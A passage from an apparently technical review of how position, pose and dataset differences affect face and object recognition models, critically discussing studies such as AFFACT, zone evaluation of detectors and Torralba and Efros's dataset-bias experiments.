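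From aligned to detected faces, the error rose by 1.41 points for the network trained on aligned faces and by only 0.22 points for AFFACT. Günther and colleagues attribute the higher error on detected faces mainly to boxes that cut off parts of the face, but missing pixels should harm both networks, so most of the first network's increase came from what it had learned.

With 40 attributes per face, a difference of 1.41 points means an average of 3.8 wrong answers instead of 3.3. Some of these are not real mistakes, because CelebA contains many incorrect labels. Günther and colleagues assumed that the true error rates were at least a quarter lower than the ones they reported.

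Training on the altered copies raised the error on aligned faces by only 0.17 points, but it took about 24,000 steps instead of 5,000. AFFACT's results with automatically found points and with plain detector boxes did not differ significantly, so alignment no longer brought a clear benefit. Averaging over 162 shifted, scaled, rotated and mirrored versions of each detected face reduced AFFACT's error to 8.09%. Much of that gain came from a few attributes, such as "big lips", where the error fell from 28% to 17%. The error for "brown hair" rose.

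These figures date from 2016, and an earlier system that also worked without hand-marked points had an error of 12.7%. The experiment remains useful because both networks have the same architecture and trained on the same people. It does not isolate the effect of position, because AFFACT's training also varied size, tilt and sharpness. Its shifts were also small, with about 95% under 22 pixels, or 10% of the box width, in each direction. Moving a 56-pixel face from the middle of a 224-pixel image to a corner requires a shift of 84 pixels in both directions.

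### Finding the eyes and mouth in a shifted box

Automatic alignment needs a program that finds landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. The program usually starts from a face detector's box. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Face Alignment Methods*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2015) tested how much the result depends on that box. They ran 11 programs on 689 photographs, moving the centre of each box by between 1% and 21% of the box's size, in ten random directions for each distance. This put the face off-centre in the box without changing the photograph.

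They measured the error e as the distance between a predicted landmark and the true one, divided by the distance between the eyes. To keep a few complete failures from dominating the average, they used the area under the curve that shows what share of errors is below each value, up to 0.2. This area equals

0.2 − average of (the smaller of e and 0.2)

so a perfect program would score 0.2.

Every program got worse as the boxes moved. CFAN, the second-best program with its usual boxes, was the most sensitive:

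| Shift of the box | Score | Average error, with each error capped at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.145 | 0.055 |
| 3% | 0.137 | 0.063 |
| 5% | 0.130 | 0.070 |
| 7% | 0.121 | 0.079 |

A 7% shift increased CFAN's capped error by more than 40%, and at 10% CFAN was the second-worst program. Four other programs handled shifts below 5% fairly well.

Many of these programs place an average face shape in the box and correct it step by step. If the box is off-centre, the shape starts in the wrong place and the corrections may be too small. The programs are old, and most do not use the deep networks that later became standard, so the size of the effect may differ in newer programs.

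Yang and colleagues also replaced each program's usual face detector with another. Every program lost some accuracy, even though the boxes from most pairs of detectors overlapped by more than half. They then retrained four programs, three of them from the original 11, on the same photographs with boxes from the same detector. All four remained sensitive to shifts in the box. In a real system, the box also moves for no visible reason. In their example, the Viola–Jones face detector's box jumped by several pixels between frames of a still face.

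A developer can align new photographs in the same way as the training faces, but this may not remove dataset bias, because the alignment software has its own training data and depends on a particular kind of bounding box around the face.

### Heads turned to the side

Head direction is also unevenly distributed in face datasets, since most people look towards the camera. In *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems*, Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2017) controlled head direction by rendering artificial faces from a 3D model. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, to recognise 30 artificial people, then tested the networks on heads turned at all angles from one profile to the other.

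When trained on heads turned by at most 45 degrees, AlexNet recognised 77.6% of the test faces and VGG-16 recognised 85.9%. Both did well on angles within that range and much worse on angles outside it.

In another experiment, the training set had many frontal faces and few turned ones. AlexNet then recognised 99.23% of all test faces, compared with 99.98% after training on equal numbers at every angle. Its accuracy dropped sharply at the extreme angles, but this barely shows in the overall score. The test used 33 angles, about 5.6 degrees apart. If all the errors were at the two most extreme angles, the network would fail to recognise almost 13% of the faces there.

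The paper gives the standard deviation of the training angles as 7, without a unit. If this meant degrees, almost no heads in the training set would have been turned by more than 30 degrees, and it would be hard to explain why the network did so much better than the one trained on all angles up to 45 degrees. The training set probably contained more heads turned that far.

The networks also transferred little of what they learned about turned faces from one person to another. When half of the people faced only left in training and the other half only right, the networks were barely better at recognising a person from the missing side than if nobody had been shown from that side. Biscione and Bowers found a similar problem with letters. VGG-16 recognised each letter only in the areas where it had seen that letter. A dataset can therefore cover every angle or position overall and still leave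 gaps for individual classes.

Models can sometimes handle variation that was missing from their training data. After training on frontal faces lit from one side only, AlexNet recognised 95.6% of faces lit from all directions, and VGG-16 recognised 93.7%. The rendered faces had no hard shadows, which made the task easier. Kortylewski and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with photographs of 30 real people and found similar patterns for both angle and lighting, but they regard this test as a proof of concept.

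Some angles may simply be harder. In *PoseBias*, Choithwani, Almeida and Egger rendered 1,000 artificial people from 117 camera positions and trained a separate network for each position. Each network was tested on the same distribution of angles it was trained on, so a mismatch in angles could not cause errors. Yet with the camera at eye level, accuracy was 85.5% for frontal views but only about 40% for views from 60 degrees to either side. A single network trained evenly on all angles also did much better at some than at others.

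Choithwani and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the view matters more than bias in the training data. Their recognition networks had already trained on mostly frontal photographs, which could have favoured frontal views. However, separate landmark-finding networks that had not trained on those photographs also did worse at extreme angles. The results are noisy, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points across five repetitions of the frontal test, but this is small compared with a gap of 45 points.

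The AlexNet's score of 99.98% after even training seems to contradict this conclusion, but the task may have been too easy to reveal differences between angles. The model only had to distinguish 30 people, and the test didn't vary expression or camera height.

Moving a face within the frame changes none of its pixels, apart from possible lens distortion, whereas turning the head hides part of the face. An off-centre face should therefore not be inherently harder to recognise than a centred one, and any loss of accuracy on it would have to come from the training data or the network.

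### Generated faces in the wrong place

Image generators can also learn to associate faces with a fixed position. The generator StyleGAN2 starts from a small grid of learned numbers, the same for every picture, and enlarges it step by step into an image. In *Toward Spatially Unbiased Generative Models*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained it on aligned faces. When they shifted the grid to move the face 16 or 32 pixels from its usual place, the generator produced distorted faces.

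They then searched for the inputs that would make the generator reproduce a given photograph. This failed for faces that were not aligned, such as those moved 64 pixels right or down in a 256 × 256 pixel image.

Choi and colleagues attribute the problem to the starting grid and zero padding, which both provide the network with information about position in the image. To test this, they added explicit position codes, made of sine and cosine waves, at every level of enlargement. Shifting these codes moved the face without distorting it.

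This comparison favours the new method because it uses shifts of 16 or 32 pixels. The starting grid is 4 × 4 and each cell covers 64 pixels of the finished image, so these shifts are a quarter or half of a cell. Wave codes can move by a fraction of a cell, but the learned grid cannot do this properly. This mismatch probably causes some of the distortion. It does not explain all of it, because a generator trained on digits in the top left corner also drew them inconsistently elsewhere, even after shifts by whole cells.

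*Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs* (2020) reports that zero padding also causes "frozen structures" at the border, parts of the picture that stay the same while the rest changes. Without padding, a generator given a uniform starting grid covered the whole image with one colour or pattern. StyleGAN2's successor, StyleGAN3, removed references to absolute position from the generator, according to *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024). The discriminator, which learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, kept its old design.

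Distorted pictures from a generator show that training can tie a face's appearance to its position. They don't show that a classifier would miss the same face, because a classifier only has to detect a face, while a generator has to draw every detail of it.

### Why scanning detectors are less affected

Older face detectors were also trained on aligned faces, yet they found faces anywhere in a photograph. In *Neural Network-Based Face Detection* (1998), Rowley, Baluja and Kanade aligned about 1,050 faces to a window of 20 × 20 pixels. They made 15 training examples from each face with small random changes, including shifts of up to half a pixel and scales from 90% to 110%. Their program applied the network to a window at every pixel position in the photograph. It then repeatedly shrank the photograph by a factor of 1.2 and scanned it again, so that larger faces would also fit the window.

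Every face that fits inside a window is therefore nearly centred in one, with its centre at most half a pixel from the window's centre horizontally and vertically. Its size differs from the nearest available size by at most a factor of the square root of 1.2, or about 10%. These limits closely match the random changes in training, so the program turns each off-centre face into the kind of input the network was trained on.

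In symbols, let g be the network's score for one window. The photograph's score is

score = largest g(window at p) over all positions p

If the face moves by s pixels, the window at p + s contains the pixels that used to be in the window at p, so the network gives it the same score. The highest score stays the same, provided that the window still fits in the photograph and the new background causes no false alarm. The network can still be sensitive to position within the window. Rowley and colleagues gave it separate connections to different parts of the window because the eyes are always near the top and the mouth near the bottom.

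The disadvantage is that the program must make many decisions. It had to examine about 83 million windows in the main test set of 130 photographs, which contained 507 frontal faces. If it wrongly accepted one window in a million, it would raise about 83 false alarms. To reduce these errors, the researchers ran a partly trained network on scenery without faces, added some of its false alarms to the training set as non-faces, and repeated the process. They also combined several networks and merged overlapping detections. The system found 90.5% of the faces.

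The Viola–Jones detector, which became popular a few years later, also scans the photograph with a window, but it looks for simple patterns of light and dark rectangles. Scanning only compensates for a face's position and size. If the face is blurred or turned away from the camera, a window centred on it still contains a picture unlike those the detector was trained on. Other tests, such as zone scores on a face-mask dataset or trials on collections the detectors weren't trained on, are needed to measure how much performance modern detectors lose in practice.

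A network that processes the whole photograph at once does no such search. Suppose a developer trains one on AFFACT's aligned crops, where the mouth is always 41 pixels below the eyes, and then gives it a living-room photograph shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels. A face at the side of the room might have only 10 pixels between eyes and mouth. Its position and size would both differ from those in the training images. Global pooling could help with the change in position, but not with the change in size.

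A non-exhaustive search of research preprints found no study that trained a whole-image face classifier on centred faces and then measured its accuracy on the same faces away from the centre, though one may exist. The closest evidence on large displacements comes from other objects, such as the digits that Szabó and Horváth moved to the edge. For faces, the studies described here cover small shifts within a crop, changes of angle and generated pictures. The 40% accuracy on off-centre faces in the running example is invented.

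### When faces and non-faces come from different collections

The design of MIT 6.S191's *Debiasing Facial Detection Systems* (2026), an exercise from a university course on deep learning, illustrates another problem that whole-image face classifiers can have. Students train a small convolutional network to classify images as "face" or "not a face". All the faces come from CelebA, and all the other pictures come from non-human categories of ImageNet.

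Any property that separates the two collections then separates faces from non-faces:

| | CelebA | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Face | used in training | missing |
| No face | missing | used in training |

The network could learn to recognise a face, but it could also learn other features that CelebA pictures share, perhaps a large blurred background around a person in the middle, or traces of resizing and compression. Both rules fit the training data equally well. Such cues can be very strong. In the X-ray study by Vangala and colleagues, file properties alone were enough to predict the label within the training pool.

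The network's structure would also let it use the face's position. Like VGG, it flattens its last feature map, so the next layer has separate weights for each position. If CelebA faces are always in the same place, the weights that would process a face elsewhere get little useful training.

The exercise measures accuracy on 5,000 pictures from the training data, where both rules work. Its separate test set contains only faces, in four groups by skin tone and sex, and students compare the average probability of "face" across the groups. This suits the exercise's purpose of revealing demographic bias, but a program that answered "face" to every picture would get a perfect result in all four groups.

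Students then train a second network that encodes each face as 100 numbers and samples rare kinds of face more often during training. This can give more weight to faces with dark skin or sunglasses if CelebA contains them. But every face still comes from CelebA, so a property that all its pictures share remains a perfect cue for a face.

MIT 6.S191 does not measure how much the network relies on the difference between the collections, and neither do the other face studies discussed here. Filling the two missing cells of the table could measure this. Faces from ImageNet photographs, cropped and aligned like those in CelebA, would show whether the network still recognises a face from another source. CelebA pictures with the face painted over would show whether it still outputs "face" when only the surroundings are left. The painted area could itself affect the output, so the test would also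 need ImageNet pictures with a similar patch.

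## Detectors scored separately at the centre and the border

Modern detectors also do worse on faces near the edge of a photograph. *Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divided test images into nested rings and scored the detector separately in each. On photographs of people with and without face masks, the detector scored 70.9 in the middle and 60.4 at the border. Position may not be the cause, because faces near the border may also look different.

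### Zone precision

Zone precision (ZP) is average precision calculated only from the objects and detections whose centres lie in one zone of the image. The detector still processes the whole image. To define n rings in an image of width W and height H, Zheng and colleagues use nested rectangles R(0), R(1), …, R(n), where R(i) has

top left corner = (r × W, r × H)

bottom right corner = ((1 − r) × W, (1 − r) × H)

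r = i / (2n)

Each ring is the part of one rectangle that lies outside the next. With five rings, R(i) covers (1 − i/5)² of the image, which gives these areas:

| Ring | Distance from the nearest edge, as a share of width or height | Share of the image area |
|---|---|---|
| Border | 0–10% | 36% |
| Second | 10–20% | 28% |
| Third | 20–30% | 20% |
| Fourth | 30–40% | 12% |
| Centre | 40–50% | 4% |

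A face centred at 85% of the width and 60% of the height is 15% from the right edge, so it belongs to the second ring even if its box extends into the border ring. A face centred in the border ring can take up at most 20% of the image's width or height, depending on which edge is nearest, before the frame cuts it off.

Zheng and colleagues tested GFocal, a detector that makes predictions at every cell of its feature maps, on five datasets. PASCAL VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs, and the other three show face masks, fruit and safety helmets. Each test used a detector trained on images from the same dataset.

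| Dataset | Whole image | Border | Second | Third | Fourth | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 52.2 | 34.3 | 39.6 | 42.5 | 46.6 | 56.1 |
| COCO | 40.1 | 31.1 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 38.5 | 43.8 |
| Face masks | 71.3 | 60.4 | 67.1 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 70.9 |
| Fruit | 76.6 | 60.8 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 75.3 | 83.8 |
| Helmets | 49.7 | 45.9 | 47.9 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 47.8 |

Each score is an average over ten IoU thresholds, so both missed faces and poorly fitting boxes lower it. A score of 60.4 therefore does not mean that the detector found 60.4% of the faces.

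An earlier paper by the same group, *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), gives lower scores for face masks, 55.3 at the border and 66.8 in the centre, but the gap between them is about the same.

The whole-image score for face masks is higher than the score of any ring, so it can't be an average of the five ring scores. It is probably higher because a detection can fall into a different ring from its object. If a face is centred 11% from the edge and the detector's box is centred 9% from the edge, the face counts as missed in the second ring and the box counts as a false alarm in the border ring, however well the box fits.

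Such mismatches probably don't explain the low scores at the border. The border ring has only one neighbouring ring, and relative to its area, it shares less than half as much boundary with other rings as the rest do. If objects were evenly spread, these mismatches would affect it least.

The density of objects could matter more. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the objects in two zones of the same size and raises 20 false alarms in each. In a zone with 100 objects, its precision is 80 / 100 = 80%. In a zone with 25 objects, its precision is 20 / 40 = 50%. Because objects are sparse near the border, ZP could be lower there even if the detector missed no larger a share of them. A developer who worries about missed faces should therefore also calculate recall for each ring.

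In the earlier paper, Zheng and colleagues argue that the whole-image score depends heavily on a small zone in the middle, where many objects are. On PASCAL VOC and COCO, it is higher than the score of every ring outside the centre, and these rings make up 96% of the image. The researchers therefore proposed spatial equilibrium precision (SP), which weights each ring's score by its area:

SP = 0.36 × border + 0.28 × second + 0.20 × third + 0.12 × fourth + 0.04 × centre

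For the face-mask scores in the table, this gives 65.4 instead of 71.3. SP is a rough estimate of how the detector would do if faces were spread evenly over the image. Like importance weighting, it can give a lot of weight to a few objects. The hypothetical developer's test set has only about 40 off-centre faces. If ten of these were in the border ring, the standard error of her detector's recall there could be as high as 16 points.

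### Heads near the top of the image

The helmet dataset has almost no gap between centre and border. Zheng and colleagues explain in the earlier paper that heads and helmets tend to be near the top of these images. The border ring combines the top with the bottom and sides, so a good score at the top can make up for a poor one at the bottom. In *Zone Evaluation*, Zheng and colleagues also scored five horizontal strips of equal height:

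| Strip | Face masks | Helmets |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 69.1 | 44.7 |
| Second | 69.7 | 52.8 |
| Middle | 69.8 | 49.8 |
| Fourth | 63.8 | 44.4 |
| Bottom | 53.4 | 36.6 |

For helmets, the best and worst strips differ by 16.2 points, so the small gap between the rings is misleading. For face masks, the top three strips score almost the same, and most of the loss is at the bottom. From left to right, five vertical strips score 63.4, 68.3, 72.9, 71.0 and 66.4. These scores differ less than those between top and bottom.

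Being near an edge therefore doesn't always lower the score much. If zero padding were the only cause, scores should drop about as much for faces at the top as for faces at the bottom, unless the padding was uneven. A more likely explanation is that few faces in the training photographs were at the bottom of the frame. Faces there may also be cut off more often.

### Differences between detectors

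Detectors with the same overall score can perform differently near the border. The table shows results on COCO. The YOLOv8-s result comes from the code page for *Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

| Detector | Whole image | Border | Centre | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFocal, smaller | 40.1 | 31.1 | 43.8 | 12.7 |
| DETR | 40.1 | 29.8 | 45.7 | 15.9 |
| YOLOv5-m | 45.2 | 36.0 | 46.7 | 10.7 |
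| YOLOv8-s | 44.9 | 33.4 | 48.5 | 15.1 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 45.0 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 14.5 |
| GFocal, larger | 46.1 | 37.0 | 49.3 | 12.3 |
| Deformable DETR | 46.1 | 36.3 | 51.2 | 14.9 |

DETR, Deformable DETR and Sparse R-CNN are sparse detectors, which refine a limited set of candidate boxes instead of making predictions at every grid cell. Zheng and colleagues found these detectors tend to have larger gaps between centre and border scores than dense ones such as GFocal. The researchers suggest that attention may favour central objects during training, but do not know which component is responsible.

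YOLOv8-s is an exception to this pattern. It is a dense detector, but its gap is almost as large as DETR's and 4.4 points larger than that of YOLOv5-m, an older model with a similar overall score. Attention does not always widen the gap, either. Mask R-CNN's gap was 12.2 points with a transformer as its feature extractor and 13.0 with a convolutional network.

The code page lists 23 combinations of detector, network and training schedule. All 23 scored highest at the centre and lowest at the border, with gaps of 9.6 to 15.9 points. The newest detector on the list is YOLOv8-s, from 2023. A non-exhaustive search found no zone scores for detectors released in 2025 or 2026.

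Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever a text prompt describes. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, they used an image generator to paint unusual objects into photographs of streets. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO, the best of the detectors on the real photographs, missed 582 of 3,539 painted objects, or 16%. Some scenes led to misses almost every time, whatever the object, while most led to none.

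Mütze and colleagues conclude that where an object is matters more than what the object is. But in this comparison they painted every object for a given scene in the same place, so lighting or distance from the camera could also explain why some scenes were harder. The experiment does not show whether objects near the border are harder to detect.

### Testing size, position and appearance

Large objects are more common in the middle of photographs and are usually easier to detect. To check whether size caused the gap between centre and border, Zheng and colleagues grouped objects by the square root of their box area. In the strictest test, each group spanned only 4 pixels, apart from an open-ended group for the largest objects. They calculated ZP within each group and averaged the results. The gap stayed above 10 points, so box size is probably not the main cause.

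However, box size can differ from object size. If the frame cuts off most of a person, the box around the visible part is small, so the comparison may match part of a large object at the border with a whole small object in the middle.

To test position, the researchers cut all 14,976 objects out of the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images and scaled them to the same size. They placed them on black 600 × 600 pixel images in a 3 × 3 grid, one object per cell. GFocal's scores were

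| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 32.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Middle | 29.6 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| Bottom | 30.6 | 28.9 | 29.3 |

The central cell had the lowest score. Zheng and colleagues conclude that absolute position has little to do with the gap.

Crowding may have lowered the score in the central cell, which has eight neighbours. The average score falls from 30.9 in the corner cells, which have three neighbours, to 29.5 in the other outer cells, which have five. Crowding could therefore be masking a small advantage at the centre.

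The grid results probably don't mask a large position effect. If the objects are in the middle of their cells, those in the outer cells are centred 17% from the nearest edge, which puts them in the second ring. In the original photographs, scores were 16.5 points higher in the centre than in the second ring. If position had caused most of this gap, the central cell should have scored far higher than the others, but it scored lowest. The grid cannot rule out a position effect in the border ring, because none of its objects are centred there.

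Zheng and colleagues then asked whether central and border objects look different to the detector. They defined the central zone as the middle half of the image in each direction and ran photographs through a trained detector. For each object, they averaged every feature inside its box, then averaged these values over all objects of the same class and similar size in each zone. The difference between two sets of objects is

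average over sizes, classes and features of |mean feature in set A − mean feature in set B|

Objects in the test set were more similar to training objects from the same zone, centre or border, than to those from the other zone. This alone does not show that central and border objects look different, because the features being compared could also contain information about position and surroundings. The detector had processed the whole photograph before the researchers averaged the features inside each box.

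Testing central and border objects separately on the black grid gives stronger evidence. In all five datasets, objects cut from the centre of photographs scored higher in every cell than objects cut from the border. Both groups appeared at the same positions on the same background, so the difference must come from the objects themselves.

Some of this difference may be easy to see, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as imperceptible to humans. An object cut off by the edge of the photograph is still missing parts after it is moved to the grid. Also, if border objects are smaller in the original photographs, enlarging them to the common size makes them blurrier than central objects. The researchers say they could not measure the effects of blur and occlusion because detection datasets rarely include labels for them. A rough check for missing parts would be to leave out every object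 whose box touches the edge of the photograph.

### Changing the training signal in each zone

Differences in appearance might matter less if border objects were more common in training. Zheng and colleagues divided PASCAL VOC images into 121 cells and compared the detector's score (ZP) in each cell with the number of test objects there. The rank correlation was above 0.45, so the detector tended to do better where test objects were more common. This doesn't show that more training objects cause better detection, partly because ZP depends on how densely objects are packed.

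They therefore changed the amount of training in each zone directly. GFocal learns from anchors, which are reference boxes spread over the image. An anchor becomes a positive example if its IoU with a true box exceeds a threshold. Raising this threshold in one zone leaves fewer positive examples there without changing the photographs.

The detector's advantage at the centre grew when it was trained with fewer positive examples near the border, and reversed when it was trained with fewer at the centre. The number of positive examples in a zone therefore affects the score there, and border objects are not so hard to detect that scores must always be higher at the centre. Adding positive examples near the border is one possible remedy.

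This experiment does not separate position from appearance either, because less training in the centre also means less training on the kinds of object found there. In the earlier paper, Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the left and right halves of the image. They trained GFocal on PASCAL VOC with no objects in the left half as positive examples. They also mirrored half the training images at random, so similar objects appeared on both sides.

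| Objects from the test images | Original images | Mirrored images |
|---|---|---|
| Left half | 28.9 | 42.3 |
| Right half | 42.0 | 28.8 |

Mirroring raised the score by 13.4 points for objects that moved from the left half to the right, and lowered it by almost as much for objects that moved from right to left. Training can therefore make a detector depend strongly on position.

The training in this experiment was extreme because the objects in the left half were unlabelled but still visible in the photographs. If the detector treated them as background, as it normally does with unlabelled areas, it was learning to ignore objects on that side. When the researchers allowed one positive example for each object on the left, the detector scored 42.8 on the left and 44.5 on the right, so a weak training signal was enough to remove most of the gap. That training still used every object on the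 left, and the result therefore doesn't show that a few off-centre faces would be enough for the face model.

The result is also consistent with the grid experiment. That detector was trained on labelled objects all over the image, though more of them were in the middle. It was therefore less likely to learn to respond differently to the same object in different places.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the effect of zero padding by giving GFocal's final layers the wider padding that had made Kayhan and van Gemert's network ignore the position of coloured blocks. On COCO, the gap between centre and border shrank from 12.7 to 10.8 points, but only because the centre lost 2.6 points while the border lost 0.7. The earlier layers kept their usual padding, so they could still provide information about position.

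The more recent *AdaSpot* (2026) shows a clearer effect of padding. Its method finds events in sports videos by selecting one region of each frame to examine in more detail. Performance dropped when the researchers padded with zeros instead of copies of the border values. They attribute this to weaker responses near the edges, which pulled the selected regions towards the middle. Example frames from tennis matches show the shift, but the experiment does not measure how well a detector finds objects near the edges.

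### The disagreement over position

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their grid result does not fit well with the findings of Szabó and Horváth, who reported large losses when objects moved to the edge. They point out that Szabó and Horváth shifted only 100 images, while the grid had 14,976 objects.

Sample size does not explain the disagreement. The 100 images were used to test classifiers, which got between 3% and 7% of them right. A classifier with a true accuracy of 70% would almost never score that low by chance. Szabó and Horváth also tested a detector, Mask R-CNN, on COCO images. Its AP fell from 33.6 to 15.6 when they shifted each image until a randomly chosen object touched the nearest edge.

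Some of this 18-point loss may come from the seams that these wrap-around shifts leave in the images, which can also cut other objects in two. A network trained on images shifted this way scored 28.4 on the shifted test images, so those images still contained most of the information needed to detect the objects. But that network had also learned to deal with the seams, so its better score doesn't show how much of the original loss came from position.

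Another important difference is that Szabó and Horváth moved objects until their boxes touched the edge, whereas the objects in the grid were probably centred about 17% from it. Object size may matter less, because an object in one grid cell covers at most a ninth of the image, and Szabó and Horváth's detector kept its confidence at the edge only for objects covering more than a quarter.

The networks had also learned from different data. The U-Nets that did badly in Szabó and Horváth's digit experiment had trained only on digits near the middle, whereas GFocal's training photographs had objects in their outer parts too, so it could have learned to handle any effect of padding there. Mask R-CNN had also trained on ordinary photographs, so its result is harder to explain this way. Its drop in performance probably comes from a mixture of seams, split objects and a real effect at the very edge.

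Both findings can therefore be correct. Position may matter near the edge, or where training objects are missing, while differences in appearance explain most of the gap farther in. The ring scores are consistent with this. On PASCAL VOC, the largest drop between neighbouring rings is 9.5 points, from the centre to the fourth ring, which is at least 30% of the width or height away from any edge. The grid experiment suggests that position does not cause this drop. For face masks, however, the score falls by 6.7 points from the second ring to the border ring, almost two thirds of the total gap. Both an edge effect and faces cut off by the frame could contribute to that fall.

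Cropping several windows from one large photograph, as suggested earlier for the face model, could separate these explanations if the test used only complete faces. If the detector lost accuracy only in the outermost windows, a border effect would be likely. If its accuracy stayed the same in every window, the gap in ordinary photographs would have to come from other differences between central and border faces.

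## Training on one dataset and testing on another

Zone scores usually come from photographs collected in the same way as the training images. A cross-dataset test trains a model on one dataset and scores it on another with the same labels, which gives a better estimate of how the model will do elsewhere. However, the two datasets may differ in position, size, background, camera and annotation rules all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a failure.

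### Telling datasets apart

Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), trained a simple classifier to name which of 12 popular datasets an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. On new images it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. Some of this is unsurprising, since certain datasets contain street scenes and others single objects. But a classifier that saw only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets still named the right one 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset mostly showed cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

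The researchers suggest four causes. Selection bias comes from how people choose images, for example by searching the internet for a keyword. Capture bias comes from how photographers take pictures. The best-known example is that the object is almost always in the middle, but the researchers also noticed that nearly all the mugs in Google's image search had their handles on the right. Label bias arises when annotators use different names or rules for the same thing. Negative set bias arises when the images without the object don't represent the rest of the world well.

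*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) reports that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle pictures show the turtle on a beach and only 15% show it underwater. This documented skew is a better example than the tank detector story, which is probably a legend.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming test with much larger collections, using a million training images each from YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from a web archive). A modern convolutional network named the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

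As a control, Liu and He drew three random sets from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could memorise a small enough training set, but it did no better than guessing on new images. So although networks can tell separately gathered collections apart, they can't do so with random splits of one collection, which also looked alike in the X-ray study by Vangala and colleagues.

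It is less clear which differences the network uses. Liu and He degraded all the images to remove traces of compression and colour processing, and accuracy stayed high. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) object that this did not remove traces of resizing. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them all to 224 × 224 pixels leaves subtle patterns that depend on the original size.

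To test this, the researchers made meaningless textures and showed them to three networks trained to name the collection an image came from. DataComp has many images around 100 pixels wide, and the networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-pixel textures to it. CC has many images around 640 pixels wide, and the networks assigned 49% to 57% of the 640-pixel textures to it. The researchers also retrained the networks on images shrunk to 112 pixels and then enlarged to 224. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.

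Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the images without using the collection names. A pretrained network, DINOv2, turned each image into a list of numbers, and a standard algorithm sorted these lists into three clusters. The best matching of clusters to collections assigned 47% of the images to the correct collection. They call this near chance and conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the supervised test suggests.

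The textures are convincing evidence that networks use traces of resizing, but it is less certain that only small differences in content remain. A score of 47% is 14 points above guessing, and even a modest score can reflect a considerable difference. If one collection had 60% portraits and 40% landscapes and another had the reverse, clusters that separated portraits from landscapes perfectly would match the collections only 60% of the time, although portraits would be one and a half times as common in the first. Liu and He found that a network trained on images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels still identified the source dataset for 68.4% of them, and few fine traces of resizing probably survive at that size.

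A network can tell two datasets apart by differences that don't affect a face model's answers, so its success doesn't prove that a model trained on one will fail on the other. Saleknia and Sabokrou also enlarged DataComp images with a program that adds fine detail. A network learned to distinguish these copies from the originals with 95% accuracy, but a face model might well give the same answer for both. For the same reason, a model's error on the second dataset can be well below the upper limit that Ben-David and colleagues derived.

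Conversely, a model can score differently on two datasets even when no classifier can tell their images apart. For example, if two teams draw bounding boxes differently on the same photographs, a detector trained on one team's boxes may score badly on the other's.

### Cross-dataset tables

Torralba and Efros measured transfer directly by training models for cars and people on each of six datasets and testing every model on all six. SUN09 and LabelMe mostly contain whole scenes, while Caltech-101 and MSRC focus on objects. The table shows average precision (AP) for car detection.

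| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL VOC | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 69.8 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 42.6 | 54.7 | 69.4 |
| LabelMe | 61.8 | 67.6 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 53.4 | 67.0 |
| PASCAL VOC | 55.8 | 55.2 | 62.1 | 56.8 | 54.2 | 74.8 |
| ImageNet | 43.9 | 31.8 | 46.9 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 67.8 |
| Caltech-101 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 | 31.4 | 100 | 29.3 |
| MSRC | 28.6 | 17.1 | 32.3 | 21.5 | 67.7 | 74.3 |

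Detectors scored an average of 72.4 on the dataset they were trained on and 44.8 on the others, a drop of 38%. The paper gives the drop as 48%, which does not match its own averages. The detector trained on Caltech-101 had a perfect score on that dataset and at most 31.4 on any other.

Each row shows one detector's scores on six tests, so differences within a row reflect both transfer and the difficulty of the tests. The PASCAL VOC detector scored higher on MSRC than on its own dataset, probably because MSRC is easier. Each column compares six detectors on the same test, so the difficulty is the same for all of them. On PASCAL VOC images, the detector trained on PASCAL VOC scored 62.1 and the others scored between 11.0 and 46.9. On MSRC, however, the PASCAL VOC detector scored slightly higher than the one trained on MSRC. The differences are noisy because each test used only 10 cars, although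 the scores are averages over 20 runs.

An object's position in the photograph can explain little of this loss, because the detector scanned each photograph window by window, as the older face detectors did. The researchers also tested a whole-image classifier that counted small visual patterns wherever they occurred. Its average AP for cars fell from 53.4 on its own dataset to 27.5 on the others, so differences between datasets other than object position can roughly halve a score.

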